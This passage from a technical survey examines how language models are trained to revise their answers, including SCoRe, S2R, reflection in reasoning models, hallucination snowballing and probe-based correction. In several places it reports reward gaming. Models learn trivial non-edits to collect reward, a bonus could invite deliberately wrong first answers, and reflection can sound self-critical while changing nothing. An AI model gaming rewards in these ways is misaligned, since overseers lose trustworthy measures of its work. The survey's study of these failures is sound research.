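Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these poor results. One is that the errors in the examples differ from those the trained model makes. The examples come from the model as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes how it answers. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. A programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro showed the same gap. The Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model,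 PaLM 2, up from 47.3% before training. When it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The other reason is that the model learns to make trivial edits. The researchers measured how much text changed between the two answers. The original model sometimes rewrote a lot, but the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

### Rewarding the improvement between two attempts

Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch in errors because the model trains on the mistakes it is currently making, but it does not prevent trivial edits. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving a poor first answer or by giving its best answer immediately and then repeating it. The reward did not favour the first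 strategy, and the model gradually came to use the second.

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, blocks this in two stages. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two attempts at a problem $x$ with the true answer $y^*$, and let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving out a weak general penalty, Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_2,y^*)\right] - \beta_2\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

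The KL penalty applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to what the original model would have written, so the model can gain reward only by writing better second attempts.

Stage II releases the first attempt and rewards both. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt,

$$b = \alpha\left(r(y_2,y^*) - r(y_1,y^*)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is ideally larger than 1. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the total reward is 2 for two right answers, 3 for a wrong answer put right, 0 for two wrong answers and −1 for a right answer spoiled. Read literally, these numbers pay more for erring and recovering than for being right twice, so a model might learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. It apparently didn't, since 60.0% of first answers were right both with the bonus and without it.

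On the 500 test problems, SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 correct answers to wrong ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.03% of the time, by McNemar's test. Pair-SFT corrected 27 and spoiled 18, a split that would occur by chance about 23% of the time. On HumanEval, a programming test, SCoRe raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, while the original model went from 53.7% to 56.7%.

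On MATH, revision raised SCoRe's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and lowered the original model's by 11.2. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these changes, so most of it comes from avoiding the original model's loss. A stricter comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers, which got 61.8% right on its first attempt. SCoRe's final 64.4% was only 2.6 points better and required a second answer. Revision did use computation efficiently when combined with voting. Voting among 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, whereas using 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

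Both stages contributed. Final accuracy was 61.4% without Stage I and 62.6% without the bonus. These results are from 2024, on models since replaced, and the researchers trained only a single round of revision. The lesson that still applies is that a model is unlikely to learn to revise if it can earn the same reward by leaving its first answer unchanged.

### Checking before correcting

A SCoRe model rewrites its answer without first having to label it correct or incorrect. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this labeling a separate step. Its models solve a problem, check the answer, and must repeat both steps until a check ends in "correct".

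Training began with a few thousand worked examples per model (3,111 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). The researchers sampled five answers to each problem and built sequences of up to three wrong attempts followed by a right one, with more wrong attempts for problems the model found harder. The wrong attempts were the model's own, which avoids the mismatch that hurt Pair-SFT. GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded any with the wrong verdict. They fine-tuned the model on the checks and the final right solution but not on the wrong attempts, so that it would not learn to repeat them.

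Reinforcement learning followed, with one of two rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole response +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. The process reward scores each step separately, giving +1 to a correct solution or check and −1 to an incorrect one. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly, wrongly rejects the solution, and then writes a wrong one and accepts it. The outcome reward penalises the whole response, including the correct first solution. The process reward gives that solution +1 and each of the other three steps −1.

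The checks were only moderately reliable. Ma and colleagues compared checks that solve the problem again with checks that test the answer another way, for example by working backwards from it. In the table below, the middle columns cover only the check on the first answer, while the last column covers every check in the response.

| Model | Kind of check | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers rejected | All verdicts that were true |
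|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Solving again | 87.3% | 67.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Another way | 77.3% | 78.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Solving again | 90.2% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Another way | 76.2% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solving again | 91.2% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Another way | 82.8% | 68.0% | 61.6% |

The researchers chose the second kind of check because it catches more errors and is less biased towards approval, although it also rejects more right answers. If 80 of 100 first answers are right, the Qwen2.5-Math checks would reject about 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Llama's first checks were correct at least 77% of the time for both right and wrong answers, but only 65.7% of all its verdicts were correct, so its later checks must have been much worse. Samanta and colleagues saw a similar decline over rounds in models without this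 training. According to Ma and colleagues, reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math's checks more accurate, raised its correction rate and lowered its corruption rate.

On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0% to 81.6% after fine-tuning and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning with the outcome reward. This version of Qwen was a raw model that had not learned to follow instructions. Its developers' instruction-tuned version scored 83.2%, and the raw model reached 80.2% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary long reasoning from another model. Llama-3.1-8B, which already followed instructions, rose from 48.0% to 49.6% after fine-tuning and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. The results support the method as an efficient way to train a small model in mathematics, but they give little reason to attribute most of the gain to revision.

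### How reasoning models came to write "wait"

SCoRe and S2R build revision into the training format, but in reasoning models it emerged from a simpler set-up. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it write long working, and reward it for a correct final answer. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two make a mistake, write "wait", go back and finish correctly, while the other six fail. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, then makes every token in the two successful attempts more probable, including "wait". Over many updates, a model that revised occasionally can come to do so regularly, even though no one rewards revision directly. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach widely known in early 2025, and developers have since taught smaller models to revise by fine-tuning them on the working of larger ones.

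When the final answer is right, the same update also reinforces every "wait" that followed a right answer and changed nothing. A model could therefore learn to sound self-critical without correcting much. Tsui found that adding "Wait" often makes a model correct a planted error. This suggests that the word can help a model correct its errors, but it does not show how often that happens in the model's ordinary reasoning.

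In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reflection in eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions per model to problems from five mathematics tests and used a language model to mark every point where the working reached a possible final answer. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

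These figures understate how much reflection helps. Most first answers were right and left reflection nothing to correct. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the reasoning after that point had, on balance, corrected about a fifth of the errors. The study also counts backtracking before the first answer as ordinary reasoning, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes models catch before then.

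The training experiments in the same paper are harder to dismiss. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after one to six possible answers and fine-tuned two models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest solutions beat training on the shortest by about 4 points, but 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection. Varying the share from 0% to 100% of training examples that contained a real correction made no clear difference to how often the models corrected themselves. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points but its gain from reflection by only 0.1. SCoRe's designers would predict this result for training that rewards the final answer and not the improvement.

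Other studies mostly agree. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks models run after an initial answer. In these checks, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong. *FoE* (2026) found that models reflect less often and less deeply after completing one solution. In later solutions, they tend to refuse a correction or make what the paper calls a fake one.

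*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. The researchers interrupted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about every 1,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and had it answer 100 times from each point. When the full attempt ended correctly, the chance of a right answer generally rose as the reasoning progressed, with occasional drops. Some rise is inevitable in attempts selected for their success, but the pattern suggests that the reasoning does more than elaborate on an answer fixed at the start.

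### From mathematics to facts

A recalled fact is harder to check than a line of algebra, because the model can check it only against the weights that produced it. Results from S2R suggest that training a model to check its answers may still help. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, rose from 61.1% to 90.8%, compared with 81.2% for the instruction-tuned version. But these are yes-or-no questions, so a model that rejects one answer has only one alternative.

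Concern that reasoning might harm factual accuracy grew in April 2025, when OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* compared two new reasoning models with the older o1. Besides SimpleQA, the table covers PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The "neither" rows show what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers, assuming both are shares of all questions.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
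| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA, neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many false answers as o1 but also more true ones. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and called for more research into the cause. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge. Of the PersonQA questions it did not get right, o3 gave false answers to 80%, compared with 30% for o1. The two models differed more in how readily they answered than in how much knowledge they had. All three are reasoning models, so the table can't show the effect of reasoning.

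The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had lower factual precision than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 in tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but R1 was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the gap. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and reports in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They reviewed 58 sources on this point and found no matched comparison establishing that any particular change improves reasoning while making a model less reliable on facts.

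The cleanest test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues did this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need only one fact. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, every model was more likely to give at least one right answer, no matter how many answers they sampled, even just one. In some cases the chance nearly doubled.

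Part of the benefit came from the extra computation a model does while generating reasoning tokens, regardless of their content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model got 26.2% of one question set right, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with its real reasoning. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, though, more filler made results worse. The rest of the benefit came from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Similarly, a model that first recalled Verstraken's work on mosses would be more likely to call her a botanist.

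This is good evidence that reasoning helps a model reach facts it has learned, but it does not show that reasoning reduces false claims. The study measured right answers but did not separate wrong answers from refusals. If reasoning turned ten refusals into five right answers and five wrong ones, accuracy and hallucination would both rise. Finding one right answer among 100 is also of little use to someone who sees only one of them.

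Other tests vary how much a model reasons and count the false claims directly. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, found that reasoning models hallucinated more often than others. Yet more reasoning did not raise a model's rate, and GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses an artificial grid world in which the experimenters know every fact. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% to 5.0% of questions at every reasoning setting from off to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% with reasoning off to 8.1% at the maximum. Nearly all of that rise came from questions about causes, where its rate climbed from 19.7% to 27.1%. The model is shown the world it is asked about, so these results are weaker evidence about facts it has to recall.

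The companies' more recent documents compare successive models but do not isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, so it cannot have come mainly from longer self-checking. The comparison may also favor the new model because the conversations were selected for older models' failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a pattern like that of o1 and o3. On factual questions without access to sources, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

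### Why reasoning models might state more falsehoods

One explanation is that errors build up as the model reasons. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reviews studies in which long reasoning added unsupported claims or amplified early mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by using a search engine to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On one question set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false recall and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and the gap shrank but did not disappear. Keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, although that requires an outside check of the facts.

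In *PhantomBench* and *HalluWorld*, more reasoning mostly did not bring more false claims, although it should have if accumulated errors were the main cause. *PhantomBench* suggests, as a partial explanation, that better recall may offset the extra errors.

Another possibility is that training is at fault. Rewarding only right answers encourages a model to guess, as with the birthday guesses described earlier. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. It also cites evidence that the order and completeness of training matter. Reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone tended to increase hallucination, while the two together could reduce it. This account fits the shift from refusals to answers between o1 and o3 and explains why a reasoning model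 might hallucinate more at every level of effort. It also fits the success of the factuality rewards described earlier, some of which lowered error rates by teaching reasoning models to withhold claims.

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) raises the further possibility that reasoning helps a model identify what a request requires without supplying the missing knowledge. For example, suppose a model is asked for a botanist who won a national prize, but the only botanist it has learned about is Verstraken. It might detect that she does not qualify and then invent a prize for her.

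## Correcting text while it is being generated

Generation-time correction uses a critic to check the answer as the model writes it, whereas a reasoning model can revise its working before it answers. Checking takes extra work throughout the answer, so its value depends partly on how much an early error harms the rest of the text.

### How one error leads to others

In the biography of Odile Verstraken, the word "marine" led to coral reefs, the Red Sea and a prize for surveying them. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that models build on their errors in this way. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Over 95% of the replies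 began with "yes" or "no". A model does too little computation per token to settle such questions, so the first word was often a guess. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

The models then justified their wrong answers with more false claims. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 recognised that it is not. Across all three kinds of question, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false justifications when it saw them in a new conversation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim a snowballed hallucination if a model makes it to stay consistent with an earlier error but can recognise it as false. The percentages may be somewhat too high because every claim the models checked was false, as in Li's test of self-judgement.

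Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. The models then answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Reasoning models now work this way by default, so these particular failures have largely disappeared. But a mistake in the reasoning steps could still snowball. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

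More recent studies have looked for the same effect in ordinary factual writing. Chakrabarti (2026, *Reliability Scales Inversely*) checked the claims in long answers from 11 open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. This may be partly because neighbouring claims tend to be equally obscure, but the pattern persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

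The larger model was less likely than the smallest to make an unsupported claim, whether or not the previous claim was supported, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable overstates the result. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the larger one. Multiplying these figures by the two ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. An error therefore made a greater difference to what followed in the larger model.

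Researchers can test whether an early error causes later ones by changing it and letting the model continue. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure questions in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. In the 97 answers that allowed a comparison, 55% of the continuations contained no errors after the right fact and 61% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

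The models also got only 2 of the 111 questions right when the researchers asked them again separately, so unlike GPT-4 with its false factors, they were not contradicting something they could otherwise recognise. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any new fact may break the chain of elaboration. Alternatively, some later errors may have been independent inventions that occurred less often in a new continuation. This second explanation is hard to rule out, because the researchers had selected answers in which the model built on its error, and almost any fresh attempt might look better than those. In Verstraken's case, changing "marine biologist" to "botanist" would probably keep the coral reefs out of her biography, but a model that knows nothing else about her might invent a herbarium instead.

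A second argument for acting early is that errors become harder to detect as later text incorporates them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of AI agents in which each agent worked on the output of the one before. A false figure that entered as a raw number ended up inside an edited conclusion. Checking at every handoff reduced the share of surviving errors by 42.2 percentage points more than using the same tools at the end. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, while the figures were still easy to compare with reference values, so the advantage does not seem to come only from having more checks.

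### Checking each sentence before the next

The most direct way to stop an error from spreading is to repair each sentence before the model starts the next. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a system that does this in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. After each sentence, a language model lists the important details, such as names, dates and places. The system looks up the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in each detail and takes the lowest one as its confidence, because an average can hide a doubtful token. If "marine" had a probability of 20% and "biologist" 99%, the average would be about 60%.

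For each doubtful detail, the system writes a yes-or-no question, searches the web and has the model answer it from the results. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that the baseball player Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida. The search results contradicted this, so the model changed the birthplace to Austin, Texas, and continued from the corrected sentence.

The researchers tested the system on articles about 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each. The share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. In separate tests of the two stages, the system detected about 88% of hallucinations and repaired 57.6% of those it detected. Together, these rates imply that it repairs about 51% of all hallucinations, which would reduce the share only to about 23%. The further drop to 14.5% is consistent with repairs to one sentence preventing errors in the next, though the calculation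 is rough because the full test used different text.

The model could repair a sentence by substituting a true detail or by deleting the false one, and the headline figures from these 2023 results do not separate the two. The system also searched the web, while the original model wrote from memory, so the same search results might have improved the original model's first draft.

FLARE, from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), allows a fairer comparison. It treats the next sentence as a provisional draft, $\hat{s}_t$, and accepts it only if the model was confident about every token:

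$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat{s}_t & \text{if every token has a probability of at least } \theta,\\ \text{LM}([D_q,x,y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\theta$ is the confidence threshold. If the draft fails the confidence check, the system searches for documents $D_q$ and the model rewrites the sentence with them in its context. The draft supplies the search query, so a search for "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" may return pages that seem to support the false claim. FLARE therefore blanks out the doubtful words or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

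Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with other ways of using a search engine. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly on two tests, one with questions that require combining several facts (2WikiMultihopQA) and one with yes-or-no questions about general knowledge (StrategyQA).

| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 | 72.9 |
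| Once, before writing | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| After every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 |
| When the next sentence looks doubtful (FLARE) | 51.0 | 77.3 |

FLARE beat a single search by 11.6 points on the first test, so the gain did not come only from having a search engine. On StrategyQA, searching once made the answers worse than not searching. FLARE's results there also declined when it searched for more than half of the sentences, probably because irrelevant documents interfered with generation. FLARE brought no significant gain on short conversational replies or on open-ended questions that needed long explanations.

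EVER, another method from 2023, also verifies each sentence before continuing. It distinguishes claims the evidence contradicts from claims the evidence doesn't support, and it can warn the user if a claim is still unsupported after a rewrite.

All these systems depend on good evidence, because models tend to accept whatever their context contains. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in short texts and instructed models to answer from the text. Models built on attention, the mechanism behind most current language models, repeated the falsehood at least 93% of the time in the longer texts, even when they had given the right answer without the text. This figure excludes the smallest model, which often failed to read the planted line. The models were small and had no instruction training, and they had been told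 to rely on the text. Still, the experiment suggests that a bad search result could lead a model to replace a true statement in its draft with a false one.

Correction triggered by low confidence also misses falsehoods that a model has learned well, and it may miss errors that follow from earlier ones. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, the disagreement among a model's sampled answers, for unsupported claims in four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims. A system that relies on low confidence therefore has the best chance of catching the first error in a run.

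### Choosing between unfinished answers

A system can develop several drafts at once and drop the weak ones, instead of repairing a single draft. Beam search, an old version of this idea, keeps a few of the most probable unfinished texts at each step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could prevent snowballing, because a text that began with the wrong answer might rank below one that began differently. They could not test this because OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search. For factual writing, the weakness of beam search is that it ranks texts by probability, and a coherent false story may also be probable.

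Guided search ranks drafts by a critic's score, either instead of their probability or in combination with it. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of correctly calling Verstraken a botanist each time it writes the opening sentence of her biography. In four attempts, it has a 59% chance of doing so at least once. A critic with access to an encyclopedia could keep that draft and discard the others before the model uses more computation to continue them. A critic that gives the highest score to the most common answer would probably discard the correct draft. As in training, the critic can only select from claims that the model sometimes writes.

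A critic can also guide the choice of individual tokens. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer and measured their disagreement over each possible next token $x$ as

$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ and $p_O$ are the probabilities from the writing model and the stronger model. If they give "marine" probabilities of 60% and 6%, $\delta$ is 2.3. At points of serious disagreement, the system drew the next token from a new distribution:

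$$q(x)\propto p_M(x)\,e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2+\nu\delta(x)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The term with $\lambda$ makes tokens less probable the further their $\delta$ is from that average, and $\nu$ keeps the average unchanged. The method thus suppresses the most extreme disagreements without moving the writing model closer to the stronger one on average.

In six models from three families, this reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. Answer length barely changed and the number of claims stayed within about 10%, so the reduction was not simply due to shorter answers or fewer claims. Applying the method only in the gap after an unsupported claim still prevented 21–60% of the unsupported claims that would have come next, which is better evidence of snowballing than the earlier correlations. The 35–74% range uses the best setting for each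 model, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. A developer who can run a stronger model at every token could also have that model write the answer instead.

### Changing the calculation behind each word

Some methods alter the model's internal calculations without consulting a second model or a search engine. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from any layer. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, explain that Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) finds, at each step, the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It then subtracts the early layer's scores from the final layer's, which favours tokens whose scores rose between the two layers.

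Suppose an early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% and "Canberra" 10% as the capital of Australia, and the final layer gives them 50% and 40%. Ordinary decoding would favour "Sydney". DoLa favours "Canberra" because its probability has quadrupled while Sydney's has not changed. This corrects the answer by making better use of knowledge the model already has. But if the later layers had raised the probability of a false answer, DoLa would make that answer more likely still.

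Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, works on the model's activations. Researchers use probes to find the attention heads (small components within each layer) that best separate true statements from false ones, and calculate the direction in which the activations for the two differ. While the model writes an answer, they push the chosen heads in the "true" direction:

$$h' = h+\alpha\sigma v.$$

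Here $h$ is a head's original output, $v$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activations along $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Both methods shift probabilities, and a shift that turns "Sydney" into "Canberra" is a real correction. Unlike the sentence-level systems, they never identify a particular claim as false. They apply the same kind of adjustment to true and false claims and cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. If the model learned nothing about Verstraken, a push in the "true" direction might make it more cautious or lead it to another guess.

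The adjustments can also affect qualities other than factual accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues tested DoLa on programming problems and short stories. It reduced the originality of most models' programs, usually by less than 3%, and the variety of wording in their stories by about 2–8%. The researchers suspect that the early layers, whose predictions DoLa subtracts, contribute to creative variation. A developer could switch the method off for fiction.

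### Replacing words already written

Ordinary language models write from left to right and cannot change earlier tokens. Diffusion language models can avoid these restrictions. The common masked version begins with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, often starting with the words it predicts most confidently. The basic form of this version cannot change a word once it has filled it in, so an early mistake can still cause errors in the rest of the text.

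Two methods from 2025 relaxed this rule. ReMDM, a sampling method for such models, turns some words back into blanks so that the model can predict them again with more of the text available. Generalized interpolating discrete diffusion replaces some words in the training text with random ones, so the model learns to recognise words that do not fit and replace them directly.

This ability removes a mechanical obstacle to self-correction, but a revision that fits the surrounding text can still be false. If a draft says that Verstraken was a marine biologist who studied mosses, the model could resolve the conflict by changing "marine biologist" to "botanist" or "mosses" to "corals". Without outside evidence, which change it makes depends on what it learned in training and which words it happens to reconsider.

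### Probes that interrupt the model

A probe can check claims without a search engine or a second large model because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations as a model writes them, but not to correct them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, added a way to respond to flagged claims. They applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to Google's Gemma 3 12B.

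One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability reaches 70%, the system asks the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The original claim stays in the answer, and the system adds any retraction or correction after it before the model continues. A corrected biography might read, "Odile Verstraken was a Belgian marine biologist... actually, let me check that. She was a botanist."

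Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers to provide training data for the probes. Gemma then tried to correct 48% of the claims that Gemini had judged false and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, while 69% of the retractions were sound. Retracting a claim is much easier than finding the right replacement, so a model that earned the same reward for both would probably learn to retract nearly everything.

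The researchers trained two further probes to predict Gemini's grades for corrections and retractions, and used the predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. They capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a correction, and adjusted it during training to keep the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by altering its own activations. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas grading with Gemini would have cost about $344,000 for the searches alone.

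The table shows the results on test prompts, calculated from the paper's averages over three runs. When the probes flagged a claim, the trained model wrote 32 responses. The method selected the most common action among them and used the reward probes to pick the best response that took that action.

| | Per answer |
|---|---|
| False claims by the original model | 17.5 |
| False claims by the trained model, with no interruptions | 15.8 |
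| False claims by the trained model, with corrections and retractions in the text | 9.6 |
| – of these, flagged and corrected | 1.2 |
| – flagged and retracted | 1.9 |
| – flagged but mishandled | 2.3 |
| – never flagged | 4.2 |
| True claims that the probes wrongly flagged | 0.9 |

The paper reports a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which has three parts. Training made the model's ordinary writing more accurate, which contributed 10 percentage points. Placing corrections and retractions in the text contributed 35 points, because the model made fewer false claims afterwards. The corrections and retractions themselves contributed 13 points, after subtracting the harm to true claims. The probes caught 56% of the remaining false claims. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

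Most of the benefit therefore came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The interruptions did not have to be accurate to have this effect. Interrupting the untrained model in the same way reduced false claims from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer, although it successfully corrected or retracted only about a fifth of the false claims that the probes caught. Similarly, Sadi and colleagues found that a new wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as the right one. Expressing doubt may itself reduce later errors, whether or not the accompanying correction is true.

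Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had simply learned to say less. The original model made 63.6 checkable claims per answer. The trained model made 63.4 without interruptions and 59.1 with them. Excluding false claims, the original answers had about 46 claims and the interrupted ones about 50, so the model did not just delete claims indiscriminately. However, Gemini could not settle some of these remaining claims, and the counts do not show whether the two sets were equally informative.

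The counts also depend heavily on a single automated grader. Gemini labelled the probes' training data, graded the repairs and judged the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made could look like progress. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. Gemini was also sometimes generous about what counted as a correction. In one answer, the model cited a specific 2010 study on cancer cells, then withdrew the citation and wrote that "numerous studies" supported the general link. Gemini counted this as a correction, though it could equally be called a retraction with some general background added. Gemini also rated the original and trained models' answers about equal in overall quality, but only without interruptions, so this test provides little evidence of how readers would react to the interrupted text.

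In about 3% of answers, the interruptions derailed the model. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model retracted a true claim by saying that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and denying knowing of it. A false retraction can evidently lead to further errors, much as a false fact can.

### Delay, cost and false alarms

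Correcting text during generation slows down every answer, even those that need no correction. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences with two doubtful details in each. The method of Varshney and colleagues would need 20 calls to list the details, 40 to write questions, 40 to answer them and 40 web searches, before any repairs. It can check the details of a sentence in parallel, but the model still has to wait for the results before starting the next sentence. FLARE skips searches when the model is confident, but each rewrite discards a draft and may require the model to process its context again.

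Probes take little compute to run, but responding to their flags may take a lot. RLFR raises about six flags per answer, and responses averaged around 180 tokens in training, so writing 32 responses to each flag would take some 35,000 tokens, many times the length of the answer. The extra responses add little to the total reduction in hallucination, which by the paper's figures is about 57% with one response per flag and 58% with the best of 32. The share of caught errors that the model corrects is 18% with one response and 22% with the best of 32.

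Designers also have to decide when the system shows its text. If it displays each word immediately, the reader sees an error before the correction. Holding back each sentence until the check is complete avoids this but adds a pause. RLFR leaves the error in place, which lets the reader see what the model first wrote but makes an answer with six corrections awkward to read.

False alarms may be the most serious problem, because they can lead the model to change or withdraw true claims. About 85% of RLFR's flags were correct, but when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the trained model almost never maintained it. Before training, the model maintained such claims about 38% of the time. The change occurred because maintaining a claim earned no reward. As a result, the system changed or withdrew 0.9 true claims per answer, while correcting 1.2 false claims and retracting another 1.9.

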